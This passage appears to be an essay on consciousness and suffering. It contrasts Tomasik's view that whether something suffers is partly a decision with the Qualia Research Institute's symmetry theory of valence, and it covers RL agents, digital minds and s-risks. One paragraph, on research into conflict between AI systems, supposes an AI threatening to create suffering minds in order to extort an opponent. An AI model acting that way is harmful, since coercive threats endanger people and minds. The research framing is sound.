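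Kammerer also argues that introspection misleads us about what experience is, so we should trust it less as evidence that experience has a special value. The philosopher Leonard Dung objects that introspection can be wrong about metaphysics and still be reliable in other ways, such as when we use it to distinguish pain from the smell of hot chocolate. Kammerer replies that the belief in a special value looks more like introspection's mistakes than its successes because, like those mistakes, it sets experience apart from everything else.

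Tomasik and Kammerer therefore agree that for many non-human systems, whether to call them conscious is a decision about words. Kammerer infers that we should stop using consciousness to determine who matters, while Tomasik bases the decision on his moral concern. Frankish differs from Tomasik more than he first appears to, because he thinks research can discover the facts about a creature's consciousness, though not how much weight to give its suffering.

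### Insects and learning programs

When people tell Tomasik that an insect is too simple and automatic to be conscious, he asks whether they would have predicted their own consciousness from a description of their neurons. He wonders how they can be sure that an insect isn't conscious if they can't explain why they are. A consciousness realist could make the same argument, because it relies only on our inability to explain consciousness.

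Tomasik's view changes how he treats evidence of animal pain. In 2014 Sneddon and colleagues reviewed signs of pain across animal groups and concluded that many animals can probably experience something like pain, though nobody can be completely certain. In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik objects that these behaviours and the processing behind them are part of what we mean by pain, not just clues to it. He would rather describe what insects' nervous systems do than answer yes or no to whether insects feel pain. But he largely accepts a weaker version of the reviewers' approach. He thinks internal processing matters more than outward behaviour and is hard to inspect, so much remains uncertain even after watching an insect for a long time.

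Tomasik expects agony to involve classifying a stimulus as bad, learning to avoid it, focusing on its source, storing unpleasant memories and giving up other valuable things to escape. He thinks he should also disvalue such operations if he finds them outside animals. Some computer programs already do a little of this. Reinforcement-learning agents, for example, learn by trial and error from numbers that serve as rewards and punishments. In *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014), Tomasik suggests that some present-day robots and agents of this kind may be "marginally sentient".

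It is harder to say whether such an agent is happy or suffering. One might think that a reward of +5 is pleasant and a reward of -8 is painful. But suppose the agent runs forever and tries to maximise

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If the programmer adds a constant c to every reward, the total rises by c/(1 - γ) whatever the agent does, so the agent still prefers the same actions. With c = 10, the rewards of +5 and -8 become +15 and +2. The apparent pain has vanished, yet the agent behaves exactly as before. (This doesn't work if the agent can end the run early, because the constant then affects how long it tries to keep going.)

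Tomasik has also described an agent that refuses to leave a room. It might be enjoying a party, or it might be freezing and know that it is even colder outside. We could reproduce its behaviour with rewards that are all positive or all negative. With a person, we can tell from the context which is true, but a very simple agent has hardly any context. Reducing Suffering's *What Are Suffering Subroutines?* compares the problem to asking whether a boulder on a beach is more of a table or a chair. Adding a tablecloth or a backrest would help, but the bare boulder doesn't fit either concept well. A realist might answer that the agent could still have a definite feeling that its rewards don't reveal.

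### Suffering inside larger systems

In programming, a subroutine is a piece of code that performs a particular task, such as sorting a list. Tomasik uses "suffering subroutines" more broadly to mean parts of a larger system that might count as suffering in their own right, especially parts too simple to speak for themselves. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Dialogue on Suffering Subroutines* (2013), he explains why the processes that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than humans) uses merely as means to its goals might deserve moral concern. He suggests that we might consider some present-day systems somewhat conscious, including news reporting and automated stock trading.

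Tomasik argues that parts of your brain could suffer without your knowing it. In his thought experiment, the citizens of China imitate the neurons of a single brain by calling one another on the phone. A functionalist should say that this giant brain is conscious. The citizens are conscious too, but the brain has no access to their experiences, so it could be happy and relaxed while they are exhausted and miserable.

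This leads to a possibility that Reducing Suffering calls "suffering in paradise". In a future where simulated people live in constant bliss, their minds might still contain signals that compete for control of their actions and lose, and the computers running the simulation might shut down processes before they finish. If these signals and processes matter a lot, the total amount of computation might be a better guide to future suffering than how humanely a civilisation treats its citizens. A utopia could even contain more suffering subroutines than galaxies full of paperclip factories, because simulated human brains have more sophisticated parts than factory robots. Tomasik adds that an AI devoted to making paperclips might cause suffering in other ways, such as by running many simulations of evolution.

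But it is far from clear that a signal suffers when it loses. Suppose you see a garden hose that looks like a snake. One coalition of neurons pushes toward fear, while another interprets the hose as harmless and wins. Perhaps the losing coalition wanted to make you flee, or perhaps it only registered how snakelike the hose looked. Tomasik finds it more plausible that the coalition wanted you to flee if it had already begun to trigger a fight-or-flight response. But he admits that a determined critic could explain this away too, just as one could claim that a rabbit killed instantly by a bullet had only wanted to do what it had already done.

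Counting preferences is just as difficult. In another of his examples, twenty programs write to the same part of a hard disk, one after another. If each program wants its own pattern to remain there, at least nineteen are frustrated. If each only wants the disk to contain some pattern, they are all satisfied as long as the disk works. It is also unclear what counts as one subroutine, since software can copy a subroutine's instructions into the main program without changing what the program does.

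Tomasik is very undecided about whether enormous numbers of subroutines would deserve a lot of moral weight or almost none, and he feels little concern for today's software. But he thinks this uncertainty gives people who weigh suffering more heavily than happiness a reason to want subroutines to be fewer and less sentient. For example, suppose a subroutine is equally likely to have one unit of happiness or one unit of suffering, and you count suffering double. Its expected value is then 0.5 × 1 - 0.5 × 2 = -0.5, so you would rather it did not exist. This argument works equally well whether the uncertainty is about a hidden fact or about how best to apply a concept.

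### A Disneyland with no children

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom imagined a society with structures more intricate and intelligent than anything on Earth today, but with no being that is conscious or whose welfare matters. He called it "A Disneyland with no children". But Tomasik identifies consciousness with what systems compute, so he thinks any society that complex and intelligent must have some kind of consciousness, even if we would find it very alien.

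To make the idea less strange, Tomasik imagines robotic aliens who visit Earth and see globs of carbon-based tissue moving around and changing the planet's surface, much as bacteria transform a loaf of bread. The tissue does not have alien-consciousness, so the aliens regard Earth as a wasteland to be filled with happy alien children. Tomasik thinks we would be similarly parochial if we dismissed complex machines. But he calls the question "to some extent a matter of taste", and says that on reflection he too might decide that the machines' consciousness wasn't the real thing. He compares the dispute to asking whether *The Rite of Spring*, which caused an uproar when it opened in Paris in 1913, is classical music.

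Tomasik's disagreement with Bostrom doesn't follow from physicalism alone. Someone could think that consciousness is entirely physical but requires a particular kind of processing, which an intelligent society might lack. Tomasik rules out the empty Disneyland because he uses "consciousness" so broadly that even a rock has a trace of it. Calling the machine society conscious therefore tells us little until we decide how much its kind of consciousness matters.

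The disagreement affects which futures seem dangerous. Bostrom's society is sad because nobody is there to enjoy it, while Tomasik worries that such a society might contain beings who suffer. He thinks many forms of consciousness are bad in themselves and would prefer the universe to contain less consciousness overall.

### What s-risk research needs to assume

Foundational Research Institute staff developed the case for working on s-risks in papers that were not mainly about the nature of consciousness. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor argued in 2016 that reducing s-risks was a neglected priority. In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) argued that s-risks deserve attention alongside the risk of human extinction, and that a superintelligence could either cause them or help prevent them.

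Tomasik's own case for these priorities combines three independent claims: suffering has priority, the far future matters, and consciousness is partly a matter of choice. In 2017 he said that his focus on suffering came from a visceral feeling that nothing else compares to extreme suffering, and that he would keep this focus even if qualia, the private qualities of experience, were real. The philosopher David Pearce is confident both that qualia are real and that morality is about reducing suffering.

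The claim that consciousness is a matter of choice can make little difference in practice. Suppose a future civilisation runs a trillion simple programs. A realist who sees a 1% chance that each program suffers as much as a person, and a 99% chance that it doesn't suffer at all, expects as much suffering as ten billion people would have. Tomasik might know exactly how the programs work, give each one 1% of a suffering person's moral weight, and also arrive at the equivalent of ten billion people. But if all the programs are alike, the realist thinks there is a 99% chance that none of them suffer and that any effort to help them is wasted. Tomasik doesn't face this risk, although he might change the weight after learning more about the programs or reflecting on his values.

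People have encouraged Tomasik to rely on arguments from small probabilities instead of his controversial philosophy. In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, he calls this "a fair point" and agrees that the practical conclusions would be similar. He still wants to argue about consciousness because he thinks the belief that it involves a special extra ingredient distorts people's whole picture of the world.

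| Conclusion | Does it require consciousness to be partly a choice? |
|---|---|
| Vast numbers of humanlike digital minds might suffer | No. A realist only has to think it possible that such minds are conscious. |
| Insects and simple learning programs deserve some concern | No, although a realist who is sure they feel nothing can dismiss them. |
| A complex machine society must have some consciousness | No, but it does require a very broad account of consciousness. Some realists who are panpsychists would agree. |
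| Once we know how a system works, whether it suffers is partly up to us | Yes. |

Not everyone at the institute shared Tomasik's view. Kaj Sotala, who worked there, said he had not "been sold on" it after Mike Johnson of the Qualia Research Institute criticised it in 2017 as the organisation's metaphysics. Sotala doubted that suffering was impossible to define objectively, though he said he hadn't properly studied Tomasik's argument. None of the three papers he was working on at the time presupposed the view. Another staff member said that qualia realists had worked on the team part-time and as interns, and that some colleagues had no strong opinion.

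That staff member thought the team was more unusual in its attitude to ethics. Many colleagues cared especially about suffering, and some were wary of letting an open-ended process of moral reflection decide their values. The staff member would have been happy to let wiser advisers work out which computations count as suffering, but was much less willing to let them settle population ethics, which concerns the value of creating new lives. One would expect nearly the reverse if the organisation's priorities rested on a firm theory of consciousness.

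Outsiders nevertheless had some reason to associate the institute with Tomasik's view, since its website hosted his essays on the subject. According to Tomasik, the institute planned to balance them with an article defending a rival theory, but nobody wrote it.

Later research moved further away from the question of consciousness. By 2020 the organisation had published an agenda by Jesse Clifton on cooperation and conflict between advanced AI systems. One danger is that an AI might threaten to create suffering minds to extort something from an opponent who cares about them. Researchers can study why bargaining fails, or what makes a threat credible, without a theory of consciousness. The threat can work as long as the opponent believes the minds would suffer and wants to prevent it. How bad it would be to carry out the threat still depends on what those minds are like and, if Tomasik is right,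 partly on what we decide to count as suffering.

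## Does preventing suffering require an objective fact about what suffers?

If which insects and programs suffer is a matter of decision, not fact, an organisation that exists to prevent suffering may seem not to know what it is trying to prevent. Johnson (2017) made this complaint about the Foundational Research Institute in *Against Functionalism*. He and his colleagues at the Qualia Research Institute (a nonprofit he founded with Andrés Gómez-Emilsson and Romeo Stevens in December 2018, according to EA Forum's *Qualia Research Institute*) want to replace the decision with a measurement, based on an exact theory of what makes experiences feel good or bad.

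### Pleasure as symmetry

The Qualia Research Institute regards consciousness as a fundamental feature of the universe that obeys mathematical laws, much as gravity does. Its central assumption is qualia formalism, the claim that for every conscious experience there is a mathematical object isomorphic to it (Gómez-Emilsson 2020, *The Symmetry Theory of Valence 2020 Overview*). This means that every relation between parts of the experience matches a relation between parts of the object, and vice versa. Like Tomasik, Gómez-Emilsson thinks there is no élan vital, but he expects consciousness to resemble lightning and magnets, which seemed only loosely related until physicists explained both with four equations.

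The institute's researchers are also valence realists. Valence is how good or bad an experience feels, and valence realism is the view that each experience has an objective valence that someone could in principle measure. In 2016 Johnson proposed measuring symmetry. In his symmetry theory of valence, the symmetry of the mathematical object that represents an experience corresponds to how pleasant it is. A symmetry is a change that leaves an object as it was, such as turning a square by 90 degrees.

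On this theory, the symmetry that matters is in the nervous system, not in the things people enjoy. Rich food isn't symmetrical, but eating it puts the nervous system into a more symmetrical state. Over time, symmetry takes the form of harmony. Two notes an octave apart sound smooth because their overtones line up. Notes at 440 and 466 hertz, a semitone apart, produce about 26 beats a second, which most listeners find rough. Gómez-Emilsson thinks that pain and anxiety involve a similar roughness in experience itself.

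More symmetry doesn't always mean more pleasure. He expects an experience resembling white noise to feel neutral, and some of the worst experiences to be almost perfectly regular, with a few flaws that cause intense dissonance. A measure of valence therefore has to distinguish consonance, dissonance and noise. He also suggests that the brain adds dissonance when it stops learning anything new, which would explain why a beautiful cathedral doesn't keep people happy forever. Each addition is plausible, but together they make it harder to name an observation that would count against the theory.

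### Looking for harmony in the brain

Nobody can observe the mathematical object directly, so the institute looks for signs of it in the brain. Its proposed test uses the neuroscientist Selen Atasoy's work on connectome harmonics. A connectome is a map of the brain's connections. Like a guitar string, it has natural patterns of vibration, which one can calculate from the map. Atasoy's method describes the activity that a scanner records at time t as a sum of these patterns:

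x(t) = a₁(t)ψ₁ + a₂(t)ψ₂ + a₃(t)ψ₃ + …

Each ψ is a pattern, and each a is how strongly that pattern is present. Gómez-Emilsson proposed comparing every pair of patterns, taking their strengths into account, and adding up the consonance, dissonance and noise. He predicts high consonance in very pleasant states. He also expects psychedelics to allow more extreme consonance and dissonance, and SSRIs, a common class of antidepressants, to reduce both by adding noise.

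In 2020 he described this test as still to be done. He said success would validate the theory but failure would not "invalidate" it, because symmetry could appear in the brain in other ways. This makes the test weak, since its result could only support the theory. He makes a riskier prediction in the discussion of Johnson's *A Primer on the Symmetry Theory of Valence* (2021). Activating the brain's pleasure centres should not feel good if something blocks the large-scale harmony that normally results, and harmony produced by other means should feel good even while the pleasure centres are inhibited. Either experiment could produce evidence against the theory if researchers first agreed on how to measure harmony.

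The most striking evidence Gómez-Emilsson cites comes from Paul Dennison's 2019 study of electrical brain activity during jhanas, deeply absorbed and often blissful states in Buddhist meditation. The recordings contained a clear rhythm at 5.6 hertz and another at 11.23 hertz, almost exactly double the frequency. Gómez-Emilsson says this would be very surprising without the symmetry theory. But any repeating wave that isn't a perfect sine wave contains faster components at whole-number multiples of its basic frequency, so the second rhythm may only reflect the shape of the first. Such patterns would be better evidence if they tracked how people felt across many states, including miserable ones.

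Abby Hoskin, a doctoral student in neuroscience and psychology at Princeton, asked Johnson for evidence of this kind. She suggested scanning people while they did things that made them feel peaceful or made them suffer, and checking whether the dissonance score changed. She also saw no reason why synchronising brain areas with different jobs should feel better, since asynchrony can be useful, for instance in keeping similar memories apart. Johnson conceded that the institute had no deeply analysed data that directly supported the theory. The institute still had to validate its algorithm on audio samples before relying on it for brains. Yet *A Primer on the Symmetry Theory of Valence* states that suffering and dissonance in the brain always occur together, a claim that Johnson's evidence at the time came nowhere near supporting.

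The Qualia Research Institute has since worked on a wider range of subjects. Its *A Review of 2024 and Plans for 2025* lists a forthcoming journal article on how to assess theories of consciousness, and a paper under review that uses cluster headaches to argue that health statistics neglect extreme pain. Qualia Computing's *QRI Research Revealed* (2025) reports that in November 2025 the institute presented its work on modelling psychedelic experiences with principles from optics, and was seeking $1.5 million for its 2026 research. Qualia Computing's *QRI Copenhagen Meetup on October 23rd; and Reflections on Models of Consciousness^7* (2026) describes further research on what jhanas and the psychedelic 5-MeO-DMT feel like. Better descriptions of experience could help test the symmetry theory, but only if researchers also have an independent measure of symmetry to compare them with.

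### Can we minimise what we can't define?

Johnson's criticisms of Tomasik could succeed even if the symmetry theory is false. Johnson directs them at the whole Foundational Research Institute, although some of its staff didn't share Tomasik's view.

Johnson argues that suffering can't be both impossible to define objectively and the thing we most need to minimise. If someone told you that "gnireffus" is the worst thing in the cosmos, but that it has no correct definition and can't be objectively detected, you would have little reason to join their campaign against it. Max Daniel, then the institute's executive director, replied that the concept of a table is supposedly just as loose, yet people talk about tables without trouble. People also pursue justice without agreeing on a definition. Johnson answers that such words lose their meaning outside their usual contexts, and that the institute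 wants to apply "suffering" to simulated brains and even video game characters.

The word "gnireffus" is empty because nobody can give an example of it, whereas suffering has many clear examples. People can oppose torture without a definition of suffering that covers every possible program. But Johnson is right about unfamiliar cases, because much of the suffering Tomasik hopes to prevent might occur in minds very unlike ours, where our examples give the least guidance.

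Johnson also argues that people who agree with Tomasik about the nature of consciousness have no way to settle who suffers. Tomasik and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky both see consciousness as computation. Yet Tomasik thinks that animals suffer extensively, while Yudkowsky, by Johnson's account, is confident that animals can't suffer because they lack higher-order reasoning. Johnson calls such disputes "intuition duels", and doubts that a theory that can't settle whether dogs suffer will help settle whether an AI does.

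Research can show how far a dog's brain represents its own states, but not whether such processes deserve concern. People sometimes change each other's minds about that by exposing an inconsistency or describing a case more fully, but they may never agree. Realism doesn't guarantee agreement either, because realists can be certain that there is a fact about dogs and have no idea how to discover it. Johnson needs a measurement that works to settle these disagreements better than Tomasik can.

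Tomasik hopes to improve our definitions by combining empathy, principles of non-discrimination and cognitive science. Johnson objects that views can converge on the truth only if there is a truth to converge on. But people can also agree for other reasons. In 2006, after finding other bodies similar in size to Pluto, astronomers adopted a definition of "planet" that excludes it. The discoveries prompted the new definition, but astronomers still had to choose it. People with similar sympathies who learn the same facts about brains might likewise settle on one standard for suffering. Their agreement wouldn't show that the standard was correct, and beings with different sympathies might choose another.

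Johnson's final worry is that three ideas could together justify anything: that suffering is what is bad, that eliminating it is critically important, and that each of us must define it for ourselves. A fanatic could define suffering to include whatever they hated and stop at nothing to destroy it. Johnson adds that the institute's staff had always been thoughtful and cooperative. Most of the danger comes from giving one goal priority over everything else, and an objective definition of suffering wouldn't remove that danger. A fanatic who could measure valence perfectly might decide to kill everyone whose valence was negative. Tomasik limits the risk in his own case by dividing his resources among several moral views.

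### Torture in a bag of popcorn

The objection that Johnson considers fatal is that the same physical process can be interpreted as different computations. If you shake a bag of popcorn, the motion of the kernels will match a computer simulation of someone being tortured under some contrived interpretation, but not under others. If suffering is a computation, and nothing objective settles which computation the popcorn performs, then nothing settles whether you tortured anyone. Tomasik can answer as he does for gas molecules, by giving contrived interpretations almost no weight.

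The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has suggested another way to exclude them, based on how much work a reading requires. Someone who claims that a waterfall plays chess can match its splashes to good moves only by working out the good moves first. A chess program with access to the waterfall would play no better or faster than one without it, so the waterfall contributes nothing. Similarly, anyone who wants to read a detailed simulation of torture into the popcorn has to compute the simulation themselves to write the key.

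This resolves the popcorn case, but Aaronson has also described a harder one, which Johnson quotes. Cryptographers can run programs on encrypted data without decrypting it. In his example, a computer simulates your brain this way, and the only key is in another galaxy. Someone with the key could use the machine to find out what the simulated brain is thinking, while everyone else would see it shuffling random strings. The answer Aaronson's test gives seems to depend on who has the key, and it would be odd if moving a key could create or end suffering. Tomasik's weighting avoids this result because it penalises the length of the translating program, not its running time. A short program could try every possible key, even if this took longer than the age of the universe.

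*Are algorithms always arbitrary?* (Percy 2024) develops the popcorn objection more carefully. To say which algorithm a physical system runs, one has to choose where the system ends, which parts are its inputs and outputs, and what their states mean. In one of Percy's examples, a blind person types a maths question into a laptop. A robot reads the laptop's screen, calculates further and speaks the answer. For the blind user, the algorithm runs through both machines, but someone watching the screen could say that it ends at the laptop. Percy argues that physics gives no reason to prefer either boundary.

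We can let a laptop's user choose what the laptop is computing. Percy argues that this won't work for consciousness, because a user already has a point of view, which is what the theory was supposed to explain. It would also mean that I could make you unconscious by describing your brain differently. Tomasik doesn't face this regress, because his observers only classify and value processes, and their choices change nothing in your brain. The problem is more serious for people who think both that consciousness is computation and that there is a further fact about who has it. Percy thinks some complex algorithms might avoid the problem even on their view.

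### Which symmetries count?

Valence realists have an interpretation problem too. How symmetrical something is depends on which of its features we include. A square has eight symmetries, made up of four rotations (including the one that leaves it where it is) and four reflections. If we ignore its sides and distances and treat its corners as a set of four points, any rearrangement leaves the set unchanged, so there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 symmetries. If we keep the sides but paint one corner red, only two symmetries remain.

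The same is true of an experience. One representation of a headache might include the exact location and intensity of every sensation, while another might include only which sensations are next to each other. The two could differ in symmetry, which would give the headache different valences. According to qualia formalism, a correct representation exists, but *A Primer on the Symmetry Theory of Valence* acknowledges that the institute still needs a way to generate it. Until then, the theory doesn't assign a definite valence to any experience.

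A realist could answer that the experience itself determines which relations belong in the representation. Orange looks more like red than blue does, whether or not a theorist includes that relation. If experiences are identical to physical structures, such as patterns in an electromagnetic field, physics might determine the relations instead. Researchers could also try several representations and keep the one that best predicts how new subjects say they feel.

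The history of temperature gives realists some hope. Thermometers filled with different liquids gave the same readings at the freezing and boiling points of water but slightly different ones in between, and for a while people had to choose a liquid by convention. In the nineteenth century, physicists developed a scale that didn't depend on any particular substance, so the earlier disagreement had not shown that temperature was up to us.

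Valence is harder to calibrate, because only some creatures can tell us how they feel. Two representations of valence might fit every human report and still imply different things about what bees feel. A realist would say that at most one is right about the bee, but might have to choose between them by simplicity, as Tomasik does with interpretations. The realist would treat simplicity as evidence about what the bee feels, whereas Tomasik treats it as part of a standard for how much to care.

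Even a perfect valence meter wouldn't tell us how much weight to give suffering. If someone spends nine hours at +10 and one hour at -50, adding these up gives 90 - 50 = +40, a good day overall. Someone who counts suffering three times as heavily gets 90 - 150 = -60 and would rather the day had never happened, even though the readings are the same. The meter also can't show whether one hour at -50 is as bad as fifty hours at -1. We could use it to find out who is suffering and how intensely, but we would still have to decide what to do about it.

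The meter's reading might also conflict with what a person says she feels. Gómez-Emilsson expects valence to be separable from behaviour in the right experiment. A patient might eat, joke and sincerely say that she feels fine while the meter reads -50. She may be in agony that her brain can't register or report. But if researchers built the meter by matching its readings to what people say, her denial is also evidence that the meter is wrong.

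### Digital minds

In the discussion of Johnson's primer, Gómez-Emilsson writes that people at the institute think digital computers can't be conscious. One reason is the binding problem, which is the problem of explaining how sights, sounds and bodily feelings processed in different parts of the brain come together in one experience. *A Primer on the Symmetry Theory of Valence* takes seriously the idea that the electromagnetic field is the physical seat of consciousness. Engineers design digital computers so that stray fields don't disturb their calculations. If a field unifies experience, a program could copy everything a brain computes, and say everything a person would say, without feeling anything.

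Percy and Gómez-Emilsson have also challenged computational theories with a thought experiment called the slicing problem. A computer that runs on flowing water carries out a program that is supposedly in pain. Someone lowers a thin barrier down the middle of every channel and gate, which makes two computers, each running the same program on half the water. Raising the barrier makes them one computer again. If the barrier created a second sufferer, then 999 barriers would result in a thousand, without adding water or changing the program. If identical programs instead share one experience, running a million copies of a suffering program is no worse than running one.

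Both answers are uncomfortable for someone who thinks there is a fact about how many sufferers exist. Tomasik can treat the problem as a choice about how to count. He could, for example, weight each computer by its share of the water, though a functionalist may wonder why the amount of water should matter. A field theory removes only part of the puzzle. If a subject ends where a region of the field ends, a tiny change that splits the region still turns one subject into two, though at least something in the physics would change at the same moment.

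The practical difference could be huge. Suppose a company runs a thousand detailed digital copies of a human brain, and the copies beg it to stop. On Tomasik's functionalist view, they would count about as much as suffering people. On the institute's view, nobody is suffering and money spent on protecting the copies would do more good elsewhere, but acting on that view could permit an atrocity if it is wrong. This disagreement is more about what consciousness consists of than about realism, since a realist functionalist would also want to protect the copies.

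Other people who doubt that there are deep facts about consciousness have started to consider how to study AI welfare without hoping for an instrument that measures how good or bad an experience feels. They want to know why thinking systems come to believe in a hard problem of consciousness. In principle, researchers could train a language model on text with all discussion of consciousness removed, and see whether it still described its inner states as private and impossible to explain. If it did, such beliefs would probably not be just a quirk of human brains or culture. The experiment would be extremely difficult, and it wouldn't show how much the model mattered morally. To judge that, these sceptics would consider things like what a system wants and whether we treat similar beings consistently.

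They also suggest building AI systems that fit our existing moral concepts, so that each is clearly a tool or clearly a person. Schwitzgebel has recommended something similar because, if we can't tell whether a system deserves rights, we risk a grave mistake whether or not we grant them. Sceptics about deep facts add that we might still disagree about how to treat a system even if we knew everything about how it works. Realists could accept the policy too, but might apply it differently. For example, a functionalist would consider a digital copy of a human brain clearly a person, while someone who thinks digital computers can't be conscious would consider it clearly a tool.
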